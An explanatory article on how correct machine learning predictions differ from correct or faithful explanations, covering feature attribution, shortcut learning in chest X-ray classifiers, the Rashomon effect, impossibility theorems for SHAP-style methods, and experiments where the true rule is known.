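# Correct predictions and correct explanations in machine learning, and how domain experts judge the explanations

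## What it means for a prediction or an explanation to be correct

Machine learning produces computer programs that take their rules from examples. In its most common form, supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray, with the output the developers want, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are close to those in the examples. The resulting trained model is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction, which may be a label, a number, a diagnosis or the final answer to a question. An explanation is an account of why the model returned that prediction. It may come from the model, from a separate method applied to the model, or from a researcher who has studied it. A prediction can be correct even if the model follows a bad rule or the accompanying explanation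 is false.

Developers hold back part of their data to measure how often a model is right. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe the usual split into training data, used to set the model's parameters; tuning data, used to choose settings; and test data, used only to measure the finished model. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction matches the reference label, so it is reliable only if the labels are correct. In one large public collection of chest X-rays, the labels come from software that searched radiologists' written reports. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, think some apparent false alarms in that collection are probably real findings that the labels missed.

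### The forms an explanation can take

Feature attribution gives each part of the input, or feature, a score for how much it contributed to the output. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture, also called a saliency map. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global scores, which describe the model as a whole (how much age matters in general), from local scores, which describe a single case (how much age mattered for this patient). One way to compute a local score is to mask or delete the feature and record how much the output changes. Another is to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. Shapley values, which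 come from game theory, average a feature's contribution over the possible combinations of other features.

Scoring each part of an input separately can miss a reason that depends on a combination of parts. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a passage of evidence. The evidence supports the claim because "the most populous county in the USA" in one text matches "Los Angeles County" in the other, so some attribution methods score pairs of phrases.

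A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, used to see what would alter a model's output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application but would approve it with a higher salary, the salary is part of the explanation. Haufe and colleagues warn that a change that alters the model's output may not alter the real-world outcome. For example, treating a symptom of a genetic condition may change a model's diagnosis without changing the condition.

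A rationale is an explanation in words that a model gives with its answer. In the design that Sun calls predict-then-explain, the system draws the answer *ŷ* from *p*(*ŷ* | *x*), where *x* is the input, and then draws the rationale *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*), so the rationale cannot have influenced the answer. An explain-then-predict system draws *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*) and then *ŷ* from *p*(*ŷ* | *x*, *z*), so the rationale can influence the answer but is not guaranteed to. Other systems learn to produce both together.

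Chain of thought follows the explain-then-predict order, because the language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Its original purpose was to improve performance on multi-step problems, and its use as an explanation is secondary. Even a coherent chain may justify an answer that was determined by something else in the input.

A researcher can also study a trained model and infer a law or rule about the world from it. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls this step *scientific inference*, separates it from auditing the model, and argues that current methods conflate the two. An inferred law can be wrong because the researcher misdescribes the model or because the model fits the world badly.

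### Four questions about one X-ray

A hypothetical classifier is trained to detect pneumonia on equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals, Northside and Southside. At Northside, 80% of the patients have pneumonia, and technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of the frame. At Southside, 20% of the patients have pneumonia, and technicians use no marker. The classifier learns to use only the marker, predicting "pneumonia" when it is present and "no pneumonia" when it is absent. This rule is right on 80% of test X-rays from the same two hospitals. The example is plausible because Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to identify the hospital had learned to detect this kind of metal token.

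Now take one Northside patient who does have pneumonia, visible as a cloudy patch in the lower right lung. The model's output is "pneumonia".

*Is the prediction right?* Yes. It matches the diagnosis, and nothing about the model's workings bears on that.

A model's rule is sound if it matches how the outcome comes about, so that the model is right for the right reasons. The rule here is unsound because it relies on the marker, which is a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the outcome in the available data but does not cause it. At a third hospital that puts a marker on every film, the model would label every patient ill.

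However, soundness does not require every feature the model uses to be a cause or sign of the disease. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who saw a high importance score for age could easily take it for a mistake.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating it as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) calls a similar notion descriptive accuracy and distinguishes it from the accuracy of the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a practical criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict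 the model's behaviour on related inputs. If the explanation for the Northside patient names the marker, an observer who believes it will correctly expect the output to flip when someone covers the marker. If the explanation names the cloudy patch, the observer will wrongly expect the model to output "no pneumonia" for a Northside patient with clear lungs.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful or true. Expert alignment is narrower and refers to the extent to which an explanation uses the evidence and inferences that specialists consider relevant. Some benchmarks score it. For example, a radiologist would accept an explanation that points to a cloudy patch on a scan and reject one that points to a marker on the image.

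The explanation that names the marker is faithful, but the rule it describes is unsound. The radiologist's objection to it is a useful objection to the model. The explanation that names the lung is plausible but false. The patch exists and is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia, but it is not why the model gave this output. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who relies on a model's forecast of reoffending and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it.

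The other pairings are possible too. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) constructed all four for a user study with chest X-rays. They placed a highlight either on the diseased region or away from it, and paired each placement with a stated faithfulness score close to 1 or close to 0.

A heatmap in the right place is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with two networks, using chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from hospitals in California and Hanoi. They divided the share of the heatmap that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so an evenly spread heatmap scores 1. For one of the networks, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and mistaken findings. When used to detect mistakes, the measure scored 0.484 at the original hospital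 and 0.618 in Hanoi, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Although it captures what a hurried reader might check, the measure is a crude substitute for a radiologist's opinion, because a heatmap can be inside the chest but on the wrong part of it.

### Counting right answers and right explanations

Suppose the developers of the invented classifier add a component that writes a rationale for each film. A radiologist marks the rationale right if it correctly describes the finding that the true diagnosis is based on, such as the cloudy patch or the clear lungs. The figures below are invented and cover 100 test films.

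| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Prediction wrong** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80%, since 80 of the 100 predictions are correct. Of those 80, 20 (25%) have a wrong explanation. The prediction and explanation are both correct in 60% of all cases. In five cases, the prediction is wrong but the explanation is right. This can easily happen when, for example, a Southside film shows a cloudy patch and the rationale describes it correctly, but the label is still "no pneumonia" because the film has no marker.

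None of this can be worked out from the totals alone. Someone who knew only that 80 predictions and 65 explanations were right could conclude only that both were right in between 45 and 65 cases. The grading therefore has to pair each explanation with its own prediction. The table also does not measure faithfulness. The label in this example always comes from the marker, so all 65 rationales that satisfied the radiologist are unfaithful.

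How often a correct answer comes with a wrong explanation depends heavily on what graders count as a wrong explanation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 written chains of reasoning and found 24 with a correct final answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning. In only two of those did the argument for the answer itself fail. One of the two problems asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model's count was correct because the relevant values do lie below 14, but the model had not validly shown that they do. Right answers with wrong explanations therefore make up about 10% of all cases if any error in the reasoning counts, or less than 1% if only errors that break the argument for the answer count.

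### Who does the evaluating

Evidence about explanations also differs in who produces it and on what task. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of this evidence.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses automatic measures and no people. A program might delete the words that an explanation highlights and record how far the model's confidence falls, or keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same. These measures are easy to run, but each is a proxy for explanation quality, and measures with the same name can differ. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a measure of faithfulness into three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

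Human-grounded evaluation gives people, who may be lay people, simplified tasks. They may pick the better of two explanations, say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, or predict the model's output from the explanation, which is called forward simulation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 participants heatmaps over artificial time series, where the region that decided a simulated classifier's output was known. The heatmap overlapped that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants predicted the output less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Some predicted it accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used, so success at forward simulation does not prove that a person understands the rule.

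The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which domain experts do the real task. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had three professional fraud analysts review real online purchases, with fraud at its actual rate of 15%. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague, and the researchers scored these decisions by the revenue lost to mistakes. The researchers found no evidence that explanations improved the decisions.

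Researchers rarely evaluate explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found 128, or 0.7%, that reported a human study.

Even a good result at the most demanding level would not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlights would describe nothing the model did.

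### Which evidence answers which question

Accuracy on test data shows how often predictions are right for inputs like those in the test set. In mathematics, a proof that someone has checked line by line shows that a particular answer is right.

To learn whether the rule is sound, researchers need cases in which a sound rule and a shortcut produce different outputs. They can use films from a hospital with different practices, remove the suspected marker from the image, or build an artificial task whose true rule they chose. Failing such a test is strong evidence against the rule, but passing it rules out only the shortcuts that the test covered.

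Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from the model's behaviour or its internal workings. Automatic measures provide this evidence directly, although each is a proxy with its own limits. Forward simulation provides noisier evidence, because the result also depends on how well people use the explanation. A radiologist cannot establish that a heatmap is faithful by inspecting it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so human judgement of its quality measures plausibility.

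Domain experts can say whether an explanation looks right to them and, if it makes a claim about the patient, whether that claim agrees with what they know. They can be wrong here too. Haufe and colleagues note that a model may use a real pattern that nobody has yet recognised, and an expert may then reject a correct explanation. Experiments in which experts do their real work test whether having the explanation leads to better decisions, which is a practical question separate from the four questions.

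## Theory: why accuracy does not settle the explanation

A model can be highly accurate without having found the real reasons for an outcome, though people often take high accuracy as a sign that it has. Many rules may fit the data equally well, and when data are scarce a false rule can even predict better than the true one. The methods researchers use to find out which rule a model follows can also mislead them.

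### Many rules can fit the same data

Suppose the technicians at one hospital put a marker on a chest X-ray whenever it shows a cloudy patch, and only then, so that radiologists read it first. Every X-ray then has both the patch and the marker, or neither. Pneumonia affects 90% of the patients whose X-rays have both and 10% of the others. Three models estimate a patient's probability of pneumonia, each starting from 0.1. Model A adds 0.8 if the X-ray shows a patch, model B adds 0.8 if it has a marker, and model C adds 0.4 for each.

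| | Patch and marker | Neither | Patch, marker covered | Marker, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Model B** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Model C** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every film the hospital produces falls under "patch and marker" or "neither", and the models give identical outputs in both columns. If an output above 0.5 counts as "pneumonia", each model is right for 90% of patients and wrong about the same 10%. A million more test films would not reveal a difference between them as long as the technicians keep to their habit. Their outputs differ only when someone changes one feature without the other, for example by covering the marker.

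Infinitely many other models fit just as well, because any two weights that add up to 0.8 give the same outputs on these films. Chance partly determines which of them training produces. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Since the patch and the marker are identical in the data, their weights in this simple model move by the same amount at every step. The gap between the two weights therefore stays the same as it was at their random starting values.

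Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell different stories. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best:

{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in *F* + ε }

Here *F* is the class of models and ε is the margin. Models A, B and C belong to the set even when ε is zero.

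The effect does not require identical features, which are rare in real data. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and Breiman notes that many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman prints three such equations as an illustration. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two. More flexible models show the same effect. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

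Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if many different models fit the data equally well, we cannot tell from the fit which of them generated the data. This problem remains even if every explanation is faithful to its model. If model A relies on the patch and model B relies on the marker, a researcher who treats a faithful explanation of either model as a discovery about pneumonia is relying on something other than accuracy.

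*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns a similar observation into a theorem. When features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof has been computer-checked in Lean. Its core is a four-line contradiction, which the X-ray models illustrate. A ranking faithful to each model must put the patch first for A and the marker first for B, so it changes between equally good models. Using the same ranking for both makes it wrong about at least one of them. The remaining option is to leave the patch and the marker unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

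### A false model can predict better than the true one

In the X-ray example the sound rule ties with the unsound ones. It can also lose. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates explanatory modelling, which tests claims about causes, from predictive modelling, which tries to get new cases right, and shows that the two can favour different models. The reason lies in how prediction error breaks down:

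expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the model's predictions over many possible training samples, and it arises when the model has the wrong form. Estimation variance is how much the model's predictions change from one training sample to another. A scientist testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, but someone who only wants good predictions will accept some bias if it reduces the variance enough to lower the total error.

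Take a greenhouse in which a plant's growth *y* depends on light *x*₁ and temperature *x*₂:

*y* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + noise

All the variables are centred (measured from their averages), and the noise has variance σ². Light and temperature both cause growth. A researcher with data on *n* plants can estimate both coefficients by least squares, the usual method for fitting a line, or leave out temperature and fit growth to light alone.

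To compare the two, split temperature into a part that follows light and a remainder, *x*₂ = *a*·*x*₁ + *r*, where *a* is the slope from regressing temperature on light in the sample. Substituting this into the equation gives

*y* = (*b*₁ + *a*·*b*₂)*x*₁ + *b*₂*r* + noise

In the sample, *r* is uncorrelated with *x*₁. Both models therefore arrive at the same estimate of the combined coefficient on light, (*b*₁ + *a*·*b*₂), and make the same error there. They differ only in how they treat *r*. The full model estimates *b*₂ from the data. This estimate has no bias, and its variance is σ²/*S*, where *S* is the sum of *r*² over the sample, that is, what remains of *x*₂'s sum of squares after regression on *x*₁. The short model in effect sets *b*₂ to zero, which has no variance but a bias of size *b*₂. For a plant whose remainder is *r*, the full model's extra squared error is *r*²σ²/*S* and the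 short model's is *r*²*b*₂². So the short model predicts better, on average over training samples, when

*b*₂²·*S* < σ²

Let *b*₂ = 0.2 and σ² = 1, and let light and temperature each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Light then leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of temperature's variance unexplained, so *S* is 0.19*n*. The errors below are for new plants with the same light and temperature values as the sample.

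| Plants in the sample | *b*₂²·*S* | Error with temperature | Error without temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 1.040 | 1.028 |
| 200 | 1.52 | 1.010 | 1.013 |

With 50 plants, the model that omits a real cause predicts better than the model with the true form. The order reverses at about 132 plants, so the true form predicts better with 200. The differences are small, roughly 1% of the error at 50 plants, but someone who chose purely by expected error would still choose the false model at that size. That model leaves out temperature, so a grower who relied on it would see no reason to use a heater. Because *a* is 0.9, its estimate of light's effect is also 0.18 per unit too high, and that excess is really the effect of temperature.

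According to Shmueli, leaving out a cause is most likely to improve prediction when the data are noisy, the omitted effect is small, the causes are highly correlated, or the sample is small. Much social and medical data fits that description. Shmueli also notes that researchers often cannot measure the thing their theory is about, a problem that larger samples would not remove. A theory may concern trust or anger, while the data contain answers to a questionnaire. The model that best predicts one set of measurements from another need not have the same form as the relationship between the things being measured.

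### One score for models that behave differently

The examples so far have assumed that the researcher knows which rule the model follows. Researchers rarely know this for a large neural network, and many use feature attribution to find out. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that researchers cannot in general use an important group of these methods to answer simple questions about what a model would do if a feature changed.

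The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores for an input *x* add up to the difference between the model's output for *x* and its average output over a baseline, which is a chosen set of reference inputs:

sum of scores = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP, a widely used method built on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. Developers have often presented such properties as reasons to trust these methods.

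In an invented example of the problem, three models award credit points based on income alone. The baseline is an applicant who earns £20,000 and gets 0 points from every model. The applicant being assessed earns £40,000.

| | From £20,000 to £30,000 | From £30,000 upwards | Points at £40,000 | Score for income | Effect of £1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rising model** | +1 point per £1,000 | +1 point per £1,000 | 20 | +20 | +1 |
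| **Falling model** | +3 points per £1,000 | −1 point per £1,000 | 20 | +20 | −1 |
| **Flat model** | +2 points per £1,000 | no change | 20 | +20 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness means that the score must equal the difference in points between the applicant and the baseline applicant, so every complete method gives income a score of +20 in all three models. The score is accurate as a comparison with the baseline, but it doesn't show how points change with income near £40,000. An applicant therefore can't use it to work out whether earning more would help, because that depends on which model is in use.

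Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen in any sufficiently rich class of models. They assume that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. They also assume that, for any behaviour inside that neighbourhood, the class contains a model that behaves that way there and continues as a piecewise linear function outside it. Reasonably large neural networks with ReLU units, a common design that computes piecewise linear functions, meet this condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

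Suppose a user wants to decide from the scores whether the output falls as a feature increases, as opposed to rising. Sensitivity is the probability that the user concludes "falls" when it does fall, and specificity is the probability that the user concludes "rises" when it does rise, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. The main theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any way of using its scores,

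specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The same limit applies when testing whether a model responds at all to a suspected shortcut, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so the methods might still work for most models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. They analysed a very simple family of curves, *f*(*x*) = *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, and showed that for suitable baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and compared the scores with what the networks did when one feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple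 tables of data, but on images every method they tried did about as well as guessing.

The theorem does not cover every case. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the feature changed and looking at the outputs. In the credit example, one extra run at £41,000 would answer the applicant's question.

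### Whether explaining and predicting are the same thing

The idea that a successful prediction carries an explanation with it comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and statements of the particular conditions. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its column drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury; then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. The laws of expansion and heat conduction, together with the facts about the thermometer, imply both changes. The same deduction is an explanation if the event has already happened and a prediction if someone makes it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim thought this was only a practical difference in what is known and when.

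Even on Hempel and Oppenheim's view, an accurate model does not automatically explain anything, because they require the laws and conditions in an explanation to be true. A deduction from false premises can reach a correct conclusion, but they would not count it as an explanation. Hempel later defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

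In the best-known counterexamples, a correct prediction fails to explain what it predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a flagpole and its shadow. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle and the same law, but this does not explain why the pole is that tall. In another example, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Men who take the pills never become pregnant, so the prediction is perfect, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant.

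Many philosophers conclude that an explanation has to cite causes. Diagnostic models often rely on the effects of a disease instead, such as the cloudy patch that pneumonia produces on a chest X-ray. A model can reliably infer pneumonia from the patch, but the patch does not explain why the patient fell ill.

Causes are also hard to infer from accurate predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two different causal arrangements can produce the same statistical relations. In one, *B* causes both *A* and *C*; in the other, *A* causes *B*, which causes *C*. A model that predicts *C* from *A* could be equally accurate in both, although changing *A* would affect *C* only in the second arrangement.

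#### Sullivan on the link between model and world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that when a model predicts well without providing understanding, the obstacle is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the opacity of neural networks. Sullivan calls this lack link uncertainty, and first illustrates it with a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a board and moved any counter when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This showed how mild individual preferences could segregate a city, but it could not show why any actual city is segregated until researchers had evidence about why people move.

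Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or benign. Dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The second predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because it partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, so it offers hypotheses more than explanations. The third classified people as gay or straight from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women on a measure where 50% is chance. Its developers offered the result as support for a theory that prenatal hormones shape both the face and sexual orientation. But the network relied partly on grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures,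 which prenatal hormones do not explain, so its high accuracy gave almost no support to the theory.

The comparison is persuasive about accuracy but less so about opacity. Medical knowledge supports a rule based on the cloudy patch, but that helps only if the researcher has model A and not model B. To find out, the researcher has to look inside the model or experiment on it. Sullivan accepts that some high-level knowledge of the model is necessary, and suggests that saliency maps can supply enough of it to rule out obvious proxies. Bilodeau and colleagues' results on images make that suggestion doubtful. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions another part of the argument, the analogy with simplified models like Schelling's. Jensen considers machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing what produces them.

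#### Buijsman on accurate systems and good decisions

In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the accuracy of the system and the accuracy of the decisions can differ. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, uses this point to respond to the view that a doctor may use a sufficiently accurate system without knowing why it works, as doctors have long used some drugs. The response focuses on whether such systems improve outcomes. Buijsman cites an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86% of the time. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Too much trust in a system can also make decisions worse. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those who had a system with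 85% accuracy did worse than those who had one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they made less effort.

Buijsman adds that people need reasons to contest a decision, and that developers need them to correct a recurring error. But there is little evidence that explanations fix these problems. In the studies Buijsman reviews, feature scores and counterfactuals did little to improve people's decisions, while explanations designed to make an answer easy to check helped more. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better outcomes, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. Buijsman's argument is about when it is right to use a system, and it explicitly leaves aside whether accuracy alone can justify believing an output.

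Some defenders of accuracy ask for more than a good test result. One version of their view, as Buijsman describes it, would reject a system that infers criminality from faces, however accurate it was, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Sullivan similarly asks for evidence linking a model to the phenomenon it predicts.

### Could enough varied tests leave only sound rules?

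Defenders of accuracy can reasonably answer much of this by calling for more varied tests. The X-ray models are equally accurate only because the patch and the marker always occur together at that hospital, and their accuracy would differ on films from a hospital with different practices. If testers keep varying the conditions, each shortcut should fail somewhere, and eventually only rules that follow the real causes should remain accurate. Hempel defended the link between prediction and explanation in a similar way. Small white spots inside the cheeks reliably precede the other symptoms of measles without explaining them, but Hempel suggested that a local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. The rule "spots, then measles" would then fail under unusual conditions and so would not be a genuine law.

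Whether varied testing is enough depends first on the training data. In the greenhouse example, suppose a researcher trains both models on 50 plants and tests them in a new greenhouse where heaters have made temperature independent of light. The model that ignores temperature still has the lower expected error, about 1.09 against 1.21 for the model of the true form. As derived earlier, the comparison for a plant with remainder *r* is between *r*²*b*₂² and *r*²σ²/*S*, and *r*² cancels. With so little information about temperature in the training data, the false model therefore has the lower expected error under every test condition that separates the two. Varying the conditions during training helps. If light and temperature had been uncorrelated in the original 50 plants, *S* would have been 50 and *b*₂²·*S* would have been 2, enough for the true form to predict better.

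Unlimited and varied training data would remove this difficulty, but someone would still have to decide what to vary. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels. Testers can try only a small selection, so they use their knowledge of the subject to choose changes they think might matter. Audits of working medical models have found shortcuts that the developers had not anticipated.

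A long record of successful predictions may also cover less variety than it seems to. Shmueli's example is Ptolemaic astronomy, which places the Earth at the centre. Navigators kept using it long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong. It worked on every ocean and in every season, but all of those successes involved predicting directions in the sky as seen from the Earth. Galileo added a different kind of evidence when he observed phases of Venus that Ptolemy's arrangement could not produce. Similarly, a modern neural network predicted planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravitation.

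Even if a model gave the right output for every possible input, so that its rule was equivalent to a correct one, an explanation of it could still be wrong. If lenders really did become less willing to lend to people earning above £30,000, the falling credit model would be exactly right about every applicant, but SHAP would still give income a score of +20 for someone earning £40,000. An applicant who took that score as advice to earn more would lose points.

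## Experiments in which the true rule is known

Researchers can rarely compare a model's rule with the true one, because outside artificial tasks nobody knows the true rule completely. One solution is to choose a rule and generate examples from it. Researchers train a model on some of the examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. They then test whether the model follows the chosen rule, using cases in which that rule and a likely substitute give different outputs. Since many rules can fit the same examples, a model can predict the remaining examples accurately without following the chosen rule.

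In one variant, researchers add an artificial shortcut, such as a tag in the corner, to real photographs or X-rays. They then know one feature the model relies on and can check whether an explanation method reveals it.

### Benefit claims and tort law

In 1993 Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. To qualify, a claimant must:

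- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the UK
- have less than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated and extended Bench-Capon's experiment. They described each claimant by the 12 facts these conditions require, plus 52 random numbers unrelated to eligibility. Half of the claimants qualified. They trained small neural networks on either 2,400 or 50,000 claimants and ran the whole procedure 50 times.

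The way Steging and colleagues generated the ineligible claimants mattered a great deal. In what can be called multiple-failure data, they made each ineligible claimant fail one chosen condition and set the other facts mostly at random, so most fail several (4.1 on average). In single-failure data, each ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition. They also built test sets for individual conditions. In the age set, for example, every claimant meets the other five conditions, so only age and gender decide the outcome.

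The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Multiple-failure test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2,400 multiple-failure** | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| **2,400 single-failure** | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| **50,000 multiple-failure** | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| **50,000 single-failure** | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

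The networks in the first row correctly classified 99% of new claimants of the kind they had trained on. On the distance test they scored 50%, which a network could get by approving everyone. On the age test they did worse than a network that rejected everyone, which would score 57.5%. Bench-Capon had already found the reason, which is that a network that checks only four of the six conditions can classify 98.95% of multiple-failure cases correctly. A claimant who is too young usually has too much capital or too few contributions as well, so the network loses little accuracy by ignoring age. But it would pay the benefit to a 30-year-old who met the other five conditions.

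Twenty times as much data of the same kind raised the age and distance scores only to 60% and 64%. Switching to single-failure data raised both to about 86% without adding any cases. The networks could also learn the two conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the random numbers, networks trained on multiple-failure data scored about 98% or more on both tests.

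The same researchers also tested networks on a real body of law, the Dutch rules on when a person must repair damage. Ten yes-or-no facts determine the outcome, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of them scored perfectly or nearly so on every test. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about 35% of the possible cases, still scored 98–99% on ordinary test data. On a test of imputability, meaning whether the act can be held against the person, they scored 91–94%, but always answering "yes" would score 87.5%. For cases that failed the condition, the networks' average output was 0.875 when it should have been 0, and Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability. The accuracy figures suggest a slightly milder failure, since the networks got between half and three quarters of those cases wrong if all the errors fell on them.

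#### What SHAP and LIME revealed

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to the benefit networks, which shows whether an explanation method would have exposed the problem without the special test sets. For networks trained on 2,400 multiple-failure cases, SHAP partly exposed it. Most of the relevant facts got high scores and the random numbers got low ones, but gender and patient type were not among the 20 highest-scoring features, and distance scored no higher than the random numbers. Someone who knew the benefit rules could see from these scores that something was missing.

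Networks trained on 50,000 multiple-failure cases scored just 64% on the distance test, even though the scores for each input looked right. Distance and patient type both ranked high, and gender ranked low, which is reasonable because it matters only for people aged 60 to 64. The networks used the right facts in the wrong way, and separate scores for distance and patient type could not show this because living nearby counts in favour of one kind of claimant and against the other.

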